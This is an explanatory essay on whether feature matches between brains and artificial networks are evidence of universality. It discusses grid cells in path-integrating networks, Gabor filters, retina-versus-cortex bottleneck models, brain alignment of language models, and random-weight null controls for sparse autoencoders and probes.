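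The researchers concluded that if biologists had not already discovered grid cells, training networks on path integration would very probably not have led anyone to predict them. The experiments support this well for the kinds of network they tested. They don't rule out a role for path integration in producing the lattice, because the lattice might also require another condition that most of the 11,000 networks lacked.

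### How the output code can supply the lattice

Suppose a simulated place cell responds most at its preferred spot, and at distance d from that spot its response is

f(d) = α₁ exp(−d² / 2σ₁²) − α₂ exp(−d² / 2σ₂²)

The first term is a narrow bump with height α₁ and width σ₁, and the second is a broader one with height α₂ and width σ₂. Subtracting the broad bump creates the suppressed ring. Any such shape is a sum of waves, and in one dimension, up to a constant, the strength of the wave with frequency k is

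F(k) = α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k² / 2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k² / 2)

Setting the slope of F to zero gives a peak at

k*² = [2 / (σ₂² − σ₁²)] × ln(α₂σ₂³ / α₁σ₁³)

For example, with widths of 12 cm and 24 cm and heights of 2 and 1, the terms cancel at k = 0 and the strongest wave has k* ≈ 0.080 per centimetre, so it repeats about every 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles this distance to about 157 cm. Without the surround, F is largest at k = 0, which is a constant level of activity with no repeating pattern. Two bumps of equal height fail for the same reason. If both heights are 1, F is −12 at k = 0 and only 4.5 at the peak. A component's strength depends on the size of F, not its sign, so the constant level is again the strongest.

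The link between the place code and the network's own units comes from a theory that Sorscher's group first published as *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* in 2019. The network has to rebuild the activity of all the place cells from the activity of its units. If P is the table of place-cell activity at every location and g the firing map of one unit, the theory looks for the map that makes this quantity smallest:

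‖P − ggᵀP‖² + c(g), with gᵀg = 1

The left-hand term is the error left when a single unit has to reproduce the place cells, and c(g) is a penalty for negative activity. If the place code has the same structure everywhere in the arena, the best maps are made of the waves with the largest F(k)². Waves of the right frequency work equally well in any direction, and adding several together makes a lattice. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice, and three waves 60° apart make a hexagonal one.

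The penalty on negative activity favours hexagons. When two waves of height 1 cross, their sum ranges from −2 to 2. The sum of the three waves that form a hexagonal pattern can range from −1.5 to 3, so it can fall less far below zero and incur a smaller penalty.

This derivation doesn't involve velocity or movement, and Sorscher's group found the same kind of lattice in simple networks that reproduced the place code without receiving a velocity signal. The lattice in these models is a good way to rebuild place cells of a shape the designer chose.

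### When grid cells should and should not appear

Sorscher and colleagues replied in 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 rejoinder, the reply argued that the theory had already accounted for the failures in the sweep. The theory predicts that grid cells will be absent when the place code has no dominant frequency, and square or irregular when units can be negative. The reply also reported that grids were robust to the width of the place cells, and that plain Gaussian place cells could produce square lattices.

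In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues answered both points with more experiments. They tested widths from 8 to 20 cm, compared with 11 to 13 cm in the reply, using networks as large as the reply's. Grids again appeared at some widths but not others. The square lattices from Gaussian place cells depended on a high learning rate, a particular training algorithm and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and none of these improved path integration. The theory also did not describe the trained networks very precisely, because ruling out negative activations increased the number of square lattices as well as hexagonal ones.

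Part of the disagreement is about emphasis. The highlights of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues mention path integration and non-negative firing but not the output code, although a summary on the same page calls centre-surround outputs essential. Sorscher and colleagues also write that grid cells alone do not imply path integration, and that they train networks on place cells to explore possible circuits, not to model how an animal develops. On that reading, the two groups agree that the output code matters and disagree mainly about whether it is a reasonable constraint or a way of building in the expected result.

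In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used data from real place cells to test two of the theory's assumptions: that individual place cells have a centre-surround shape, and that the population represents every part of a room in the same way. They found evidence against both. For example, real place cells crowd around borders, landmarks and rewards. This seriously weakens the theory as an explanation of biological grid cells, but it does not affect the theory's mathematics or its account of the artificial networks.

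Dorrell and Whittington reach a similar judgement. They do not think the need for fine tuning rules out the theory, because the brain might use the right settings. They are more troubled that nobody has observed the place cells the theory requires.

They also show that, in these models, path integration aligns the hexagonal maps that the output code produces. Without path integration, models that reproduce a centre-surround code develop two sets of hexagonal maps, one rotated by about 30° relative to the other. When the network also has to path-integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a real module.

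### Several modules from other objectives

Other researchers have obtained grid cells without asking a network to imitate place cells. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, began with three general demands. Activity must be non-negative and limited. Different positions must produce clearly different activity. And each movement must change the activity by the same rule wherever the animal is, which they write as

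g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

where g(x) is the activity at position x and T(Δx) is a matrix that depends only on the movement.

The measure of "clearly different" turned out to be crucial. For each pair of positions x and x′, the objective includes a cost of

exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

weighted by how often the animal visits the two positions and how important it is to distinguish them. The cost is 0.61 when the two patterns of activity are a distance σ apart, and 0.01 when they are 3σ apart. Pushing them further apart gains almost nothing, so the best code concentrates on positions that are still easy to confuse. One module confuses positions that are a lattice spacing apart, and a second module with a different spacing can separate them. The optimal code had several hexagonal modules.

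That study optimized a mathematical description of a code. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues then trained a recurrent network that received velocities and did not have to output its position, and they obtained several modules of grid cells (*Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, 2023). The training rewarded the network for separating different positions, using little of its capacity, and making equal steps in space produce equal changes in activity.

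These models still depend on choices made by people who knew about grid cells. However, each demand can be justified without reference to a lattice, and the number of modules is not set in advance but results from the model. The match is therefore more informative than one produced by a centre-surround code. Dorrell and Whittington know of only these two models that derive several properly aligned modules as the best solution, and both use the same measure of separation.

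*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a recurrent network trained on a different task, in which it receives distorted sensory input and movement signals and learns to predict what it will sense next. Each unit either excites or inhibits all the others it connects to, like most biological neurons. The network developed both grid and place units in its hidden layers, and the place units appeared first, as place cells do in young animals. It also reproduced how the animals' cells respond when an experimenter removes a wall or joins two rooms. Connecting a network that develops grid units to another that develops place units did not work, so the result still depends on how the researchers set up the model.

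### What the trained networks lack

Dorrell and Whittington think the field has largely converged on one explanation for grid cells, which is that they are a precise code for position that an animal can update from its own movements, under biological limits such as non-negative firing. None of these requirements is enough alone, since place cells would be a better code if precision were the only aim. If neurons are plentiful, place cells are optimal even when the code must support path integration.

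As of a January 2026 review, no model that derives grid cells from a task or an objective had reproduced all four properties the review lists. Standard recurrent networks can develop a hexagonal, properly aligned module, but usually only one. The models with several modules use a separate matrix of weights for each movement, so they cannot develop conjunctive cells, which respond to position and direction together. Standard recurrent networks could in principle develop conjunctive cells, but nobody had reported a network that used them for path integration.

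Conjunctive cells matter because they seem to be part of the brain's mechanism. In hand-designed attractor models, the two-dimensional counterparts of the fly's ring, an ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. These send signals back to grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in the direction of travel, which shifts the activity that way. Connections estimated from the timing of neural signals in rats and other rodents fit this arrangement.

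Trained networks may perform path integration without relying on their grid-like units. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed different sets of units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on units that fired in bands across the arena, not on those with high grid scores. Dorrell and Whittington cite later work by Chu and colleagues that explains this result. The network uses band-like units to track movement along two separate directions, and grid-like units then form because the training objective rewards them.

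Sorscher and colleagues had found the opposite in their own network, where removing the most grid-like units made navigation much worse. The role of grid-like units may differ between the two networks. Either way, a high grid score does not establish what a unit is for. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes another network, which path-integrates without any grid cells.

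The task may constrain the behaviour of a whole population more strictly than that of single cells. When an animal moves one lattice spacing, a module returns to its earlier state. Because this happens in two directions, the module's possible states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, show that path integration implies a torus under certain assumptions, including that activity is bounded and has no edges, but that it does not imply hexagons. When they built the torus into a simple network and varied its size, hexagonal maps appeared only at intermediate sizes. Why single cells have hexagonal maps is still an open problem.

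Schaeffer and colleagues made a more general version of this point in 2022. Any system that picks out ripe apples in photographs must represent round red objects, but it can spread that information over its units in many ways. If path integration can also be done with many different representations, a match between single units requires some further explanation, such as the output code.

### True descriptions and designed matches

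The networks trained on a difference of softmaxes do contain grid-like units. Plotting where such a unit fires shows a hexagonal lattice, and the grid scores are well above those of noise. The lattice is therefore a real property of these networks, not an artifact of the method.

The resemblance between the network and the brain adds almost no evidence, because the two are not independent. The researchers knew they were looking for grid cells and chose an output code that produces them. Suppose a team adjusts its settings until hexagonal units appear, and has a 0.9 chance of succeeding whether or not path integration favours grid cells. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a success is no evidence that path integration favours them.

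In Banino and colleagues' network, by contrast, the description of units as grid cells was itself doubtful. People who know about grid cells will readily see one in a patchy firing map, and a score designed to detect hexagons will pick some out of blurred noise. The comparison with the brain probably made this weak description more convincing than it should have been.

The problem is less serious for InceptionV1's curve detectors, because its builders were not adjusting the network to produce them. The zebrafish network is more like the grid-cell models, because fish movements were built into it.

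A sweep like that of Schaeffer and colleagues can measure this dependence for any feature. Researchers would vary the decisions irrelevant to the task, count the networks that succeed at it, and report how many of those contain the feature. For path integration, a much smaller share of the successful networks contained grid cells than the few networks researchers had chosen to publish suggested. Even so, *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) calls its hexagonal firing patterns part of "a convergent solution" that nobody explicitly engineered into the network. To support such a claim, researchers would need to show that the patterns survive when the output code and the other settings change.

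## Matches that shared training data can explain

Grid cells appeared reliably in path-integrating networks only when researchers had picked a suitable output code. Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes, routinely develop without such help in the first layer of networks trained on photographs, and the simple cells of V1 respond in much the same way. This is probably the least disputed match between brains and image networks, but it could arise just because both learned from views of the same world.

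### Gabor filters without a task

The weights of a Gabor filter form a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

w(x, y) = exp[−(x² + y²) / 2s²] × cos(2πx / p)

The cosine makes vertical stripes that repeat every p pixels, and the exponential fades them out over a distance set by s. With p = 8 and s = 4, the weight is 1 at the centre and −0.61 four pixels to either side, in the middle of the neighbouring dark stripes. A unit with these weights responds strongly to a bright vertical bar and hardly at all to an evenly lit surface.

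Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained filters of this kind in 1996 from photographs alone. They treated a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns from a dictionary, each present at some strength. They then looked for the dictionary that makes this quantity smallest, on average over many patches:

Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

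Here I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is its strength in the patch. The left-hand term is the error in reconstructing the patch, and the right-hand term is a penalty that is lower when the reconstruction relies mostly on a few patterns. With S(a) = ln(1 + a²), for example, the total penalty is 1.39 for two patterns with a strength of 1 each and 1.10 for a single pattern with a strength of 1.41. Olshausen and Field also tried S(a) = |a|, which gives the expression the same form as the one a standard sparse autoencoder minimises, except that it applies to pixels instead of a network's activity.

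They ran the procedure on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, filtered to balance coarse and fine detail. The procedure used no labels and had no recognition task. The 192 patterns in the dictionary started out random, but after about 400,000 patches, nearly all of them had become small, oriented areas of light and dark, each tuned to its own scale. The patterns responded to a range of frequencies averaging 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

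These patterns suit the photographs because the photographs are full of boundaries between objects. In a small patch, a boundary usually looks like a short, straight edge, and one oriented pattern can account for most of it. Building the same edge from single pixels would take dozens of them, and building it from stripes that cross the whole patch would take many stripes that cancel out everywhere else.

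Correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough to reveal this structure. Principal components analysis, which relies on those correlations, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly did not resemble the receptive fields of known cells. Olshausen and Field got components that looked the same from random noise with the same mix of frequencies as natural images, although such noise contains no edges. They also tested their own procedure on artificial images made of scattered pixels, full-width stripes or Gabor patterns, and it recovered the elements of each, which shows that it does not turn everything into Gabor filters.

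The exact training objective does not seem to matter much. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies. The noise was enough to make the network's activity sparse, and it developed Gabor filters along with centre-surround filters, which respond to a spot that is brighter or darker than the ring around it.

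Anyone can check that a unit in the first layer is a Gabor filter by plotting its weights, which apply directly to pixels. This description is true of the network whatever caused the filter to develop, and confirming it doesn't require a comparison with the cortex. But the edges a sparse autoencoder finds may come from the data alone rather than from the network. The 1996 result supports this concern, because a very similar objective found edges in raw pixels, without any network.

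The recurrence of Gabor filters fits universality, because any system that learns an economical description of natural scenes is likely to learn something like them. This gives little reason to expect features in later layers to recur too. Olshausen and Field left the more complicated responses of later visual areas as an open problem, and their 1996 procedure produced straight edges, not curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors. Shared image statistics may also explain why those detectors match, but the experiment does not demonstrate this.

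The match is almost no evidence that recognizing objects *requires* Gabor filters. They develop without any objects to recognize, so we would almost certainly find them in both brains and artificial networks whether or not recognition depends on them. They may be needed for a different, more general task, such as representing natural scenes with little activity.

### Changing the network and keeping the photographs

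Image statistics alone cannot explain why the retina differs from V1. Both process the same scenes, but the cells that carry signals out of the retina mostly have centre-surround receptive fields, while V1 cells prefer edges. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) suspected that the difference was due to the optic nerve, which has room for far fewer fibres than there are neurons in the cortex.

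The researchers built a network in which a "retina" of two convolutional layers fed a "brain" of further layers, and they trained the whole network to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. The retina's output normally had 32 channels (a channel is one filter applied across the whole image), but in some networks they cut it to four, two or one. They trained ten copies of each design from different random starting weights. To map a channel's receptive field, they calculated how much a slight change to each pixel of a blank image would alter the channel's activation. This is closely equivalent to a standard method for mapping biological neurons with noise.

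With 32 channels, the model retina's output consisted mostly of edge detectors. With four or fewer, it consisted of centre-surround filters, and the next layer consisted mostly of edge detectors, as in animals. When the researchers added a second narrow layer to represent the relay station between the retina and V1, both narrow layers developed centre-surround filters and the edge detectors moved to the layer after them. To check that the number of neurons mattered rather than the number of cell types, the researchers let every retinal neuron learn its own weights, and centre-surround filters still formed.

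The photographs and the task stayed the same, so the width of one layer determined which of the two motifs appeared at a given stage. A narrow layer is probably not the only possible cause of centre-surround filters. Lindsey and colleagues got only edge detectors when they added noise and an activity penalty to a network without a narrow layer, but noise did produce centre-surround filters in Bricken's network, which was trained on a different task.

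The bottleneck also affected the circuit. In networks with a bottleneck, an edge detector typically took input from centre-surround units lined up along its edge, as the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for the cortex. InceptionV1 has no bottleneck before its first layer, which computes Gabor filters directly from pixels. It shares a feature with V1 but evidently not the steps that produce it, so even a secure match between features is weak evidence that the circuits match.

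Lindsey and colleagues then varied the number of convolutional layers in the "brain" from zero to four. With more layers, the retina passed on a more faithful copy of the image. With four layers and a one-channel bottleneck, a linear formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the retina's output. With fewer layers, the retina's responses were less linear and already partly separated the categories.

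Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a similar effect of depth in a different design, with ten networks at each depth from two to five layers. First-layer units in the shallowest networks were more selective for particular images and categories. The shallow networks were also less accurate on new images (about 55%, compared with 60% for the deeper ones), so depth changed both their accuracy and the features they learned.

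### Changing the images and keeping the network

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests that networks may resemble brains because both face similar tasks and similar data. Comparisons between existing networks rarely show which of these matters, since the networks usually differ in design, training and images at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues therefore trained eight versions of a single design, Meta's DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled images.

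They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs, and with magnetic recordings, which have finer timing, from four people who had viewed 22,500. They used an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's activity. Their main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images not used to fit the regression.

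Training raised the average score across the brain from 0.03 to 0.09 in the biggest network, which had 7 billion parameters, and the score at the best-predicted spot reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of training. Scores rose soonest in early visual areas, while prefrontal areas needed much more training.

The size of the network mattered less. Among four smaller networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the average rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. (The scores from the two comparisons don't line up, since the biggest network ends below the smallest, so only the differences within each are informative.)

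Raugel and colleagues tested the effect of the images by training three 300-million-parameter networks on 10 million images each. One learned from ordinary photographs, mostly from the web, another from satellite pictures, and the third from microscope images of cells. Training made all three more brain-like, but the network trained on ordinary photographs scored higher than the other two in both V1 and a prefrontal area. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though the p-value does not measure its size. They trained only one network on each kind of image, so the experiment does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

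Raugel and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ordinary photographs have the advantage because those photographs resemble what human brains have been exposed to. It is at least as plausible that the advantage comes from the test images, since both the people in the scanner and the networks were shown ordinary photographs. A network trained only on images of cells may score poorly because it handles a picture of a kitchen badly, regardless of what the viewer grew up seeing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record people's responses to satellite pictures and see which network predicts them best.

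The improvement in the other two networks is more useful for judging universality. Satellite images and pictures of cells show few everyday objects, but they share edges, textures and smooth areas with everyday scenes. If training on them makes a network more like V1, part of the resemblance can come from low-level statistics common to many kinds of image. But an encoding score pools thousands of units, so it cannot show whether the satellite network has curve detectors.

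### Models that learn from human writing

Photographs record the same world that people see, but text is itself a product of human brains. Writers use words they can easily recall, keep their sentences short enough to follow and return to things they have just mentioned, so the limits of human memory and attention probably leave traces in what they write. Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning these traces. If the model then resembles human processing, it may have inherited the resemblance from the text instead of reaching the same solution independently. For instance, the induction heads that fitted a theory of human recall may partly reflect how human authors repeat themselves.

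An inherited match is poor evidence that predicting language requires the motif, because the two systems were never independent.

One way to study how much of a match comes from the training data is to change that data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 models trained on text with three of similar design trained on protein sequences. The best text-trained models of the two types tested scored 0.46 and 0.65 at predicting brain responses to sentences, while the protein models showed almost no resemblance to the brain. Proteins are an extreme control, though, because they contain no English words at all.

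Computer code is a closer comparison. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small language models of one design, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python programs, C functions, and the same functions translated into assembly language and into machine code. Three more models kept their random starting weights. On brain recordings of people reading short passages, the average score was 0.122 for the English models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for the untrained ones. On a second set of sentences, the scores were 0.325, 0.266 and 0.274, in the same order. English had no clear advantage on two other sets of recordings.

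People write Python and C too, but training on code added almost nothing, so human authorship is not enough to produce the resemblance, at least as these scores measure it. The comparison isn't perfectly even. Every model trained for the same number of steps, but the datasets differed in size, so the Python models went through their text almost seven times while the assembly models saw about a third of theirs.

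Parra also tested which features of English matter. Consistently replacing each content word in the stories with its own invented word left the score about the same (0.115, compared with 0.107 for the original stories). Neither scrambling the word order nor swapping words for others of the same part of speech detectably lowered it. If the models had acquired a human way of processing sentences, training on scrambled text should have produced much lower scores. But the scores may be too coarse to show the difference.

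*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared models trained mainly on different languages, using brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, reached 85% of the highest possible alignment score for English listeners, 70% for French and 50% for Chinese. Baichuan2-7B has the same size and architecture, but about 55% of its training text was Chinese. It reached 85% for Chinese listeners, 59% for English and 54% for French.

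The reversal indicates that a model's training text determines whose brains it fits best, rather than something special about English. It is weaker evidence of inheritance, because a model trained mostly on Chinese is presumably better at Chinese, and any system that is good at a language might predict its speakers' responses better, however it became good. Guo and colleagues also used existing models that may differ in other ways, and each group of listeners was scanned at a different institution.

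In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The copy trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, predicted brain responses about as well as the fully trained GPT-2. The copies trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse. The 100-million-word copy still processed far more language than a child hears in that time, almost 1.9 billion tokens, because its training repeated the same text.

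AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' resemblance to the brain's language areas peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. It rose with their command of grammar and was less closely related to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. The models acquire whatever they share with the language areas early in training, and training on much more human writing doesn't increase the resemblance.

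Training a model on only as much text as a child would encounter does not show where the resemblance comes from. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that the less text a model receives, the more its behaviour depends on its architecture and starting weights, which need their own justification. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that when models seem to learn in the same order as children, the likeness is only a correlation until researchers alter the training or the architecture and get the change in development that their theory predicts.

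### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most direct test is to train networks on unnatural data. Researchers could redraw the objects in a set of photographs with only straight edges, so that a wheel became a polygon, and train InceptionV1 to name the same objects. If the network stayed accurate but had no curve detectors, the task would not require them, and they would probably usually form because ordinary photographs contain curves. The reverse experiment would keep the original photographs but replace the labels with something unrelated to shape, such as the time of day. If curve detectors still formed, they would depend little on object recognition.

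Raugel and colleagues' networks could be used for a quick version of this test. Everything in a satellite picture is about equally far away, so there are no sharp objects against blurred backgrounds. If the network trained on satellite pictures lacked high-low frequency detectors, that would suggest these detectors develop from the blur in ordinary photographs. If it had them, boundaries between textures, such as those between a town and a field, might be enough to produce them.

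To test whether human writing explains the match in language models, researchers would need training data that people didn't write. They could generate sequences with repeated patterns by computer, then check whether induction heads form and still fit the theory of human recall. If so, the habits of writers could not explain the fit. Researchers could also use models trained on protein sequences, which evolution produced.

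Experimenters can also change what an animal sees. Around 1970, they raised kittens in surroundings with stripes of only one orientation. To study the mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields in a similar way, they could raise some mice among surfaces with the same fineness of texture everywhere, and train networks on film from the same enclosures. If the networks lacked high-low frequency detectors and the mouse neurons lacked their preference for different frequencies in the two parts, experience would be the probable cause in both. If only the networks were affected, the mice would evidently not need the experience to develop the preference. Image statistics might still be responsible, because evolution could have adapted mice to ordinary scenes.

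Comparisons between species could test that possibility, but they are hard to interpret. In mice, the most common type of cell carrying signals out of the retina appears to warn of predators overhead, and makes up 13% of such cells. In primates, the most common type passes on a fairly faithful copy of the image. It makes up about half of these cells overall and more than 95% in the central retina. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to the size of the visual brain, which fits the effect of depth in their networks. But species also differ in their surroundings, their predators and their reliance on other senses, as Slapik points out.

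A better comparison would use closely related species with similar brains but different habitats, such as dense forest and open grassland. Researchers would train one network on film from each habitat and note which features differed between the networks before recording from the animals. They would then show both species the same natural scenes while recording from complete populations of retinal cells, as Lindsey and colleagues recommend, and check whether the cells differed between species in the same way as the features differed between networks.

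## Testing the methods where there is nothing to find

Experiments that vary the images or the task can show why a motif occurs in both a brain and a network, but only if it does occur in both. One way to check is to apply the same methods to a system that cannot have learned the motif, such as a network with random weights. If the motif appears there too, finding it in a trained network is little evidence that training produced it.

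In 2009, researchers used a dead salmon to test a common analysis of the time. They put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes. With a 5% threshold for each, about one in twenty will seem to respond by chance. The analysis did not correct for these false positives.

### What a null control measures

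*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a version of this test for networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and score every result in the same way. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01.

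In one demonstration, the researchers trained linear probes to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from the activity of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies with random weights. Words such as "dreadful" reveal the verdict, and random layers can pass that information on. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the trained model's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

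Another demonstration used regressions to predict places' coordinates from a model's representations of their names. The vectors that Pythia-160m looks up for each token, before any layer has processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random weights in the layers above, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

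Researchers can also randomize only some of the layers, shuffle the labels, or rotate the activity onto different axes. Rotation is a good control for claims about single units because it preserves the information in the population but changes which units carry it.

Null controls estimate the chance of a match if the finding is an artifact, which the likelihood ratio depends on. Suppose neuroscientists and interpretability researchers each use a method that detects a certain motif in 80% of systems that lack it. Even if their errors are independent, both groups will report the motif 64% of the time when neither system contains it. With a false positive rate of 5% for each method, both would report it only 0.25% of the time.

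### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. Another language model described what activated each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

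In many settings, features from models with random weights scored about as well as those from trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. An earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference between trained and random weights. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smaller models, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

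One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose a few active properties of the text, listed in z, produce the input x = Dz. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same short list z also describes the layer's output, but with different directions. So a sparse autoencoder could recover z even though the layer has learned nothing. In toy experiments, passing word vectors through a small random network even made them easier to reconstruct from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

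A description of a random network can therefore be correct. It may be true that a feature is active on the word "bank", but this is trivial because the network received the word as input. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned to compute the feature.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does show a difference, the entropy of a feature's activity over words:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

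where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. A feature that is active on one word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned, only that high average scores cannot show that they have captured it. They also cite work on chess-playing models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

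Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature stands for. The researchers fixed one or the other at its random starting values. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move during training but kept each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting point. (Two identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and two perpendicular ones have 0.)

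The results below are for one kind of autoencoder with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The three measures are the share of variation in the layer's activity that the autoencoder reconstructed, the accuracy of identifying a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, and a score for targeted edits. A successful edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

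| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Identifying a concept | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with nearly random directions also scored 0.88 for the quality of its features' descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions match trained ones. A cosine of 0.8 still lets training determine 36% of a direction's squared length, and the versions with fixed components did clearly worse on some measures. Across several layers and models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, and better scores for identifying concepts and for edits in about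 two thirds of them.

Even so, these benchmarks are poor evidence that the network uses a given feature. With tens of thousands of random features, almost any concept will correlate with some of them. Korznikov and colleagues considered the defence that features might be meaningful in groups rather than individually. When they used the five best features to identify a concept, the best random version was only 3% to 8% less accurate, in relative terms, than the fully trained autoencoder (0.83 compared with 0.90, for example).

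Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The three other types recovered almost none, although they accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not as an argument against using them.

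*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applies this kind of control to its own main finding. The researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to detect how further training on example answers changed a language model. They also detected the change with a dictionary of random directions, though they tried only one such dictionary. They concluded that the change was real, but that detecting it was no evidence about the autoencoder's features.

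Other ways of finding features do much better on random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method for finding features directly in a model's activity, without an autoencoder. In random versions of two models, none of the 175 candidate features passed the threshold. In a random version of a third model, 11 candidates passed.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

A sparse autoencoder also learns a partly different set of features each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between it and its match was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features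 for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for a smaller model shared 42%.

When nine dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these had convincing descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses. An older type of autoencoder, which uses the penalty on total feature strength described earlier, was more stable.

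Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature from one autoencoder had a close match in the others. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

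Together, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the network's activity in every run, so they were not just noise. If several features lie close to one plane, two autoencoders may find the same plane but divide it along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where genuine features packed into a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore still reflect something in the network.

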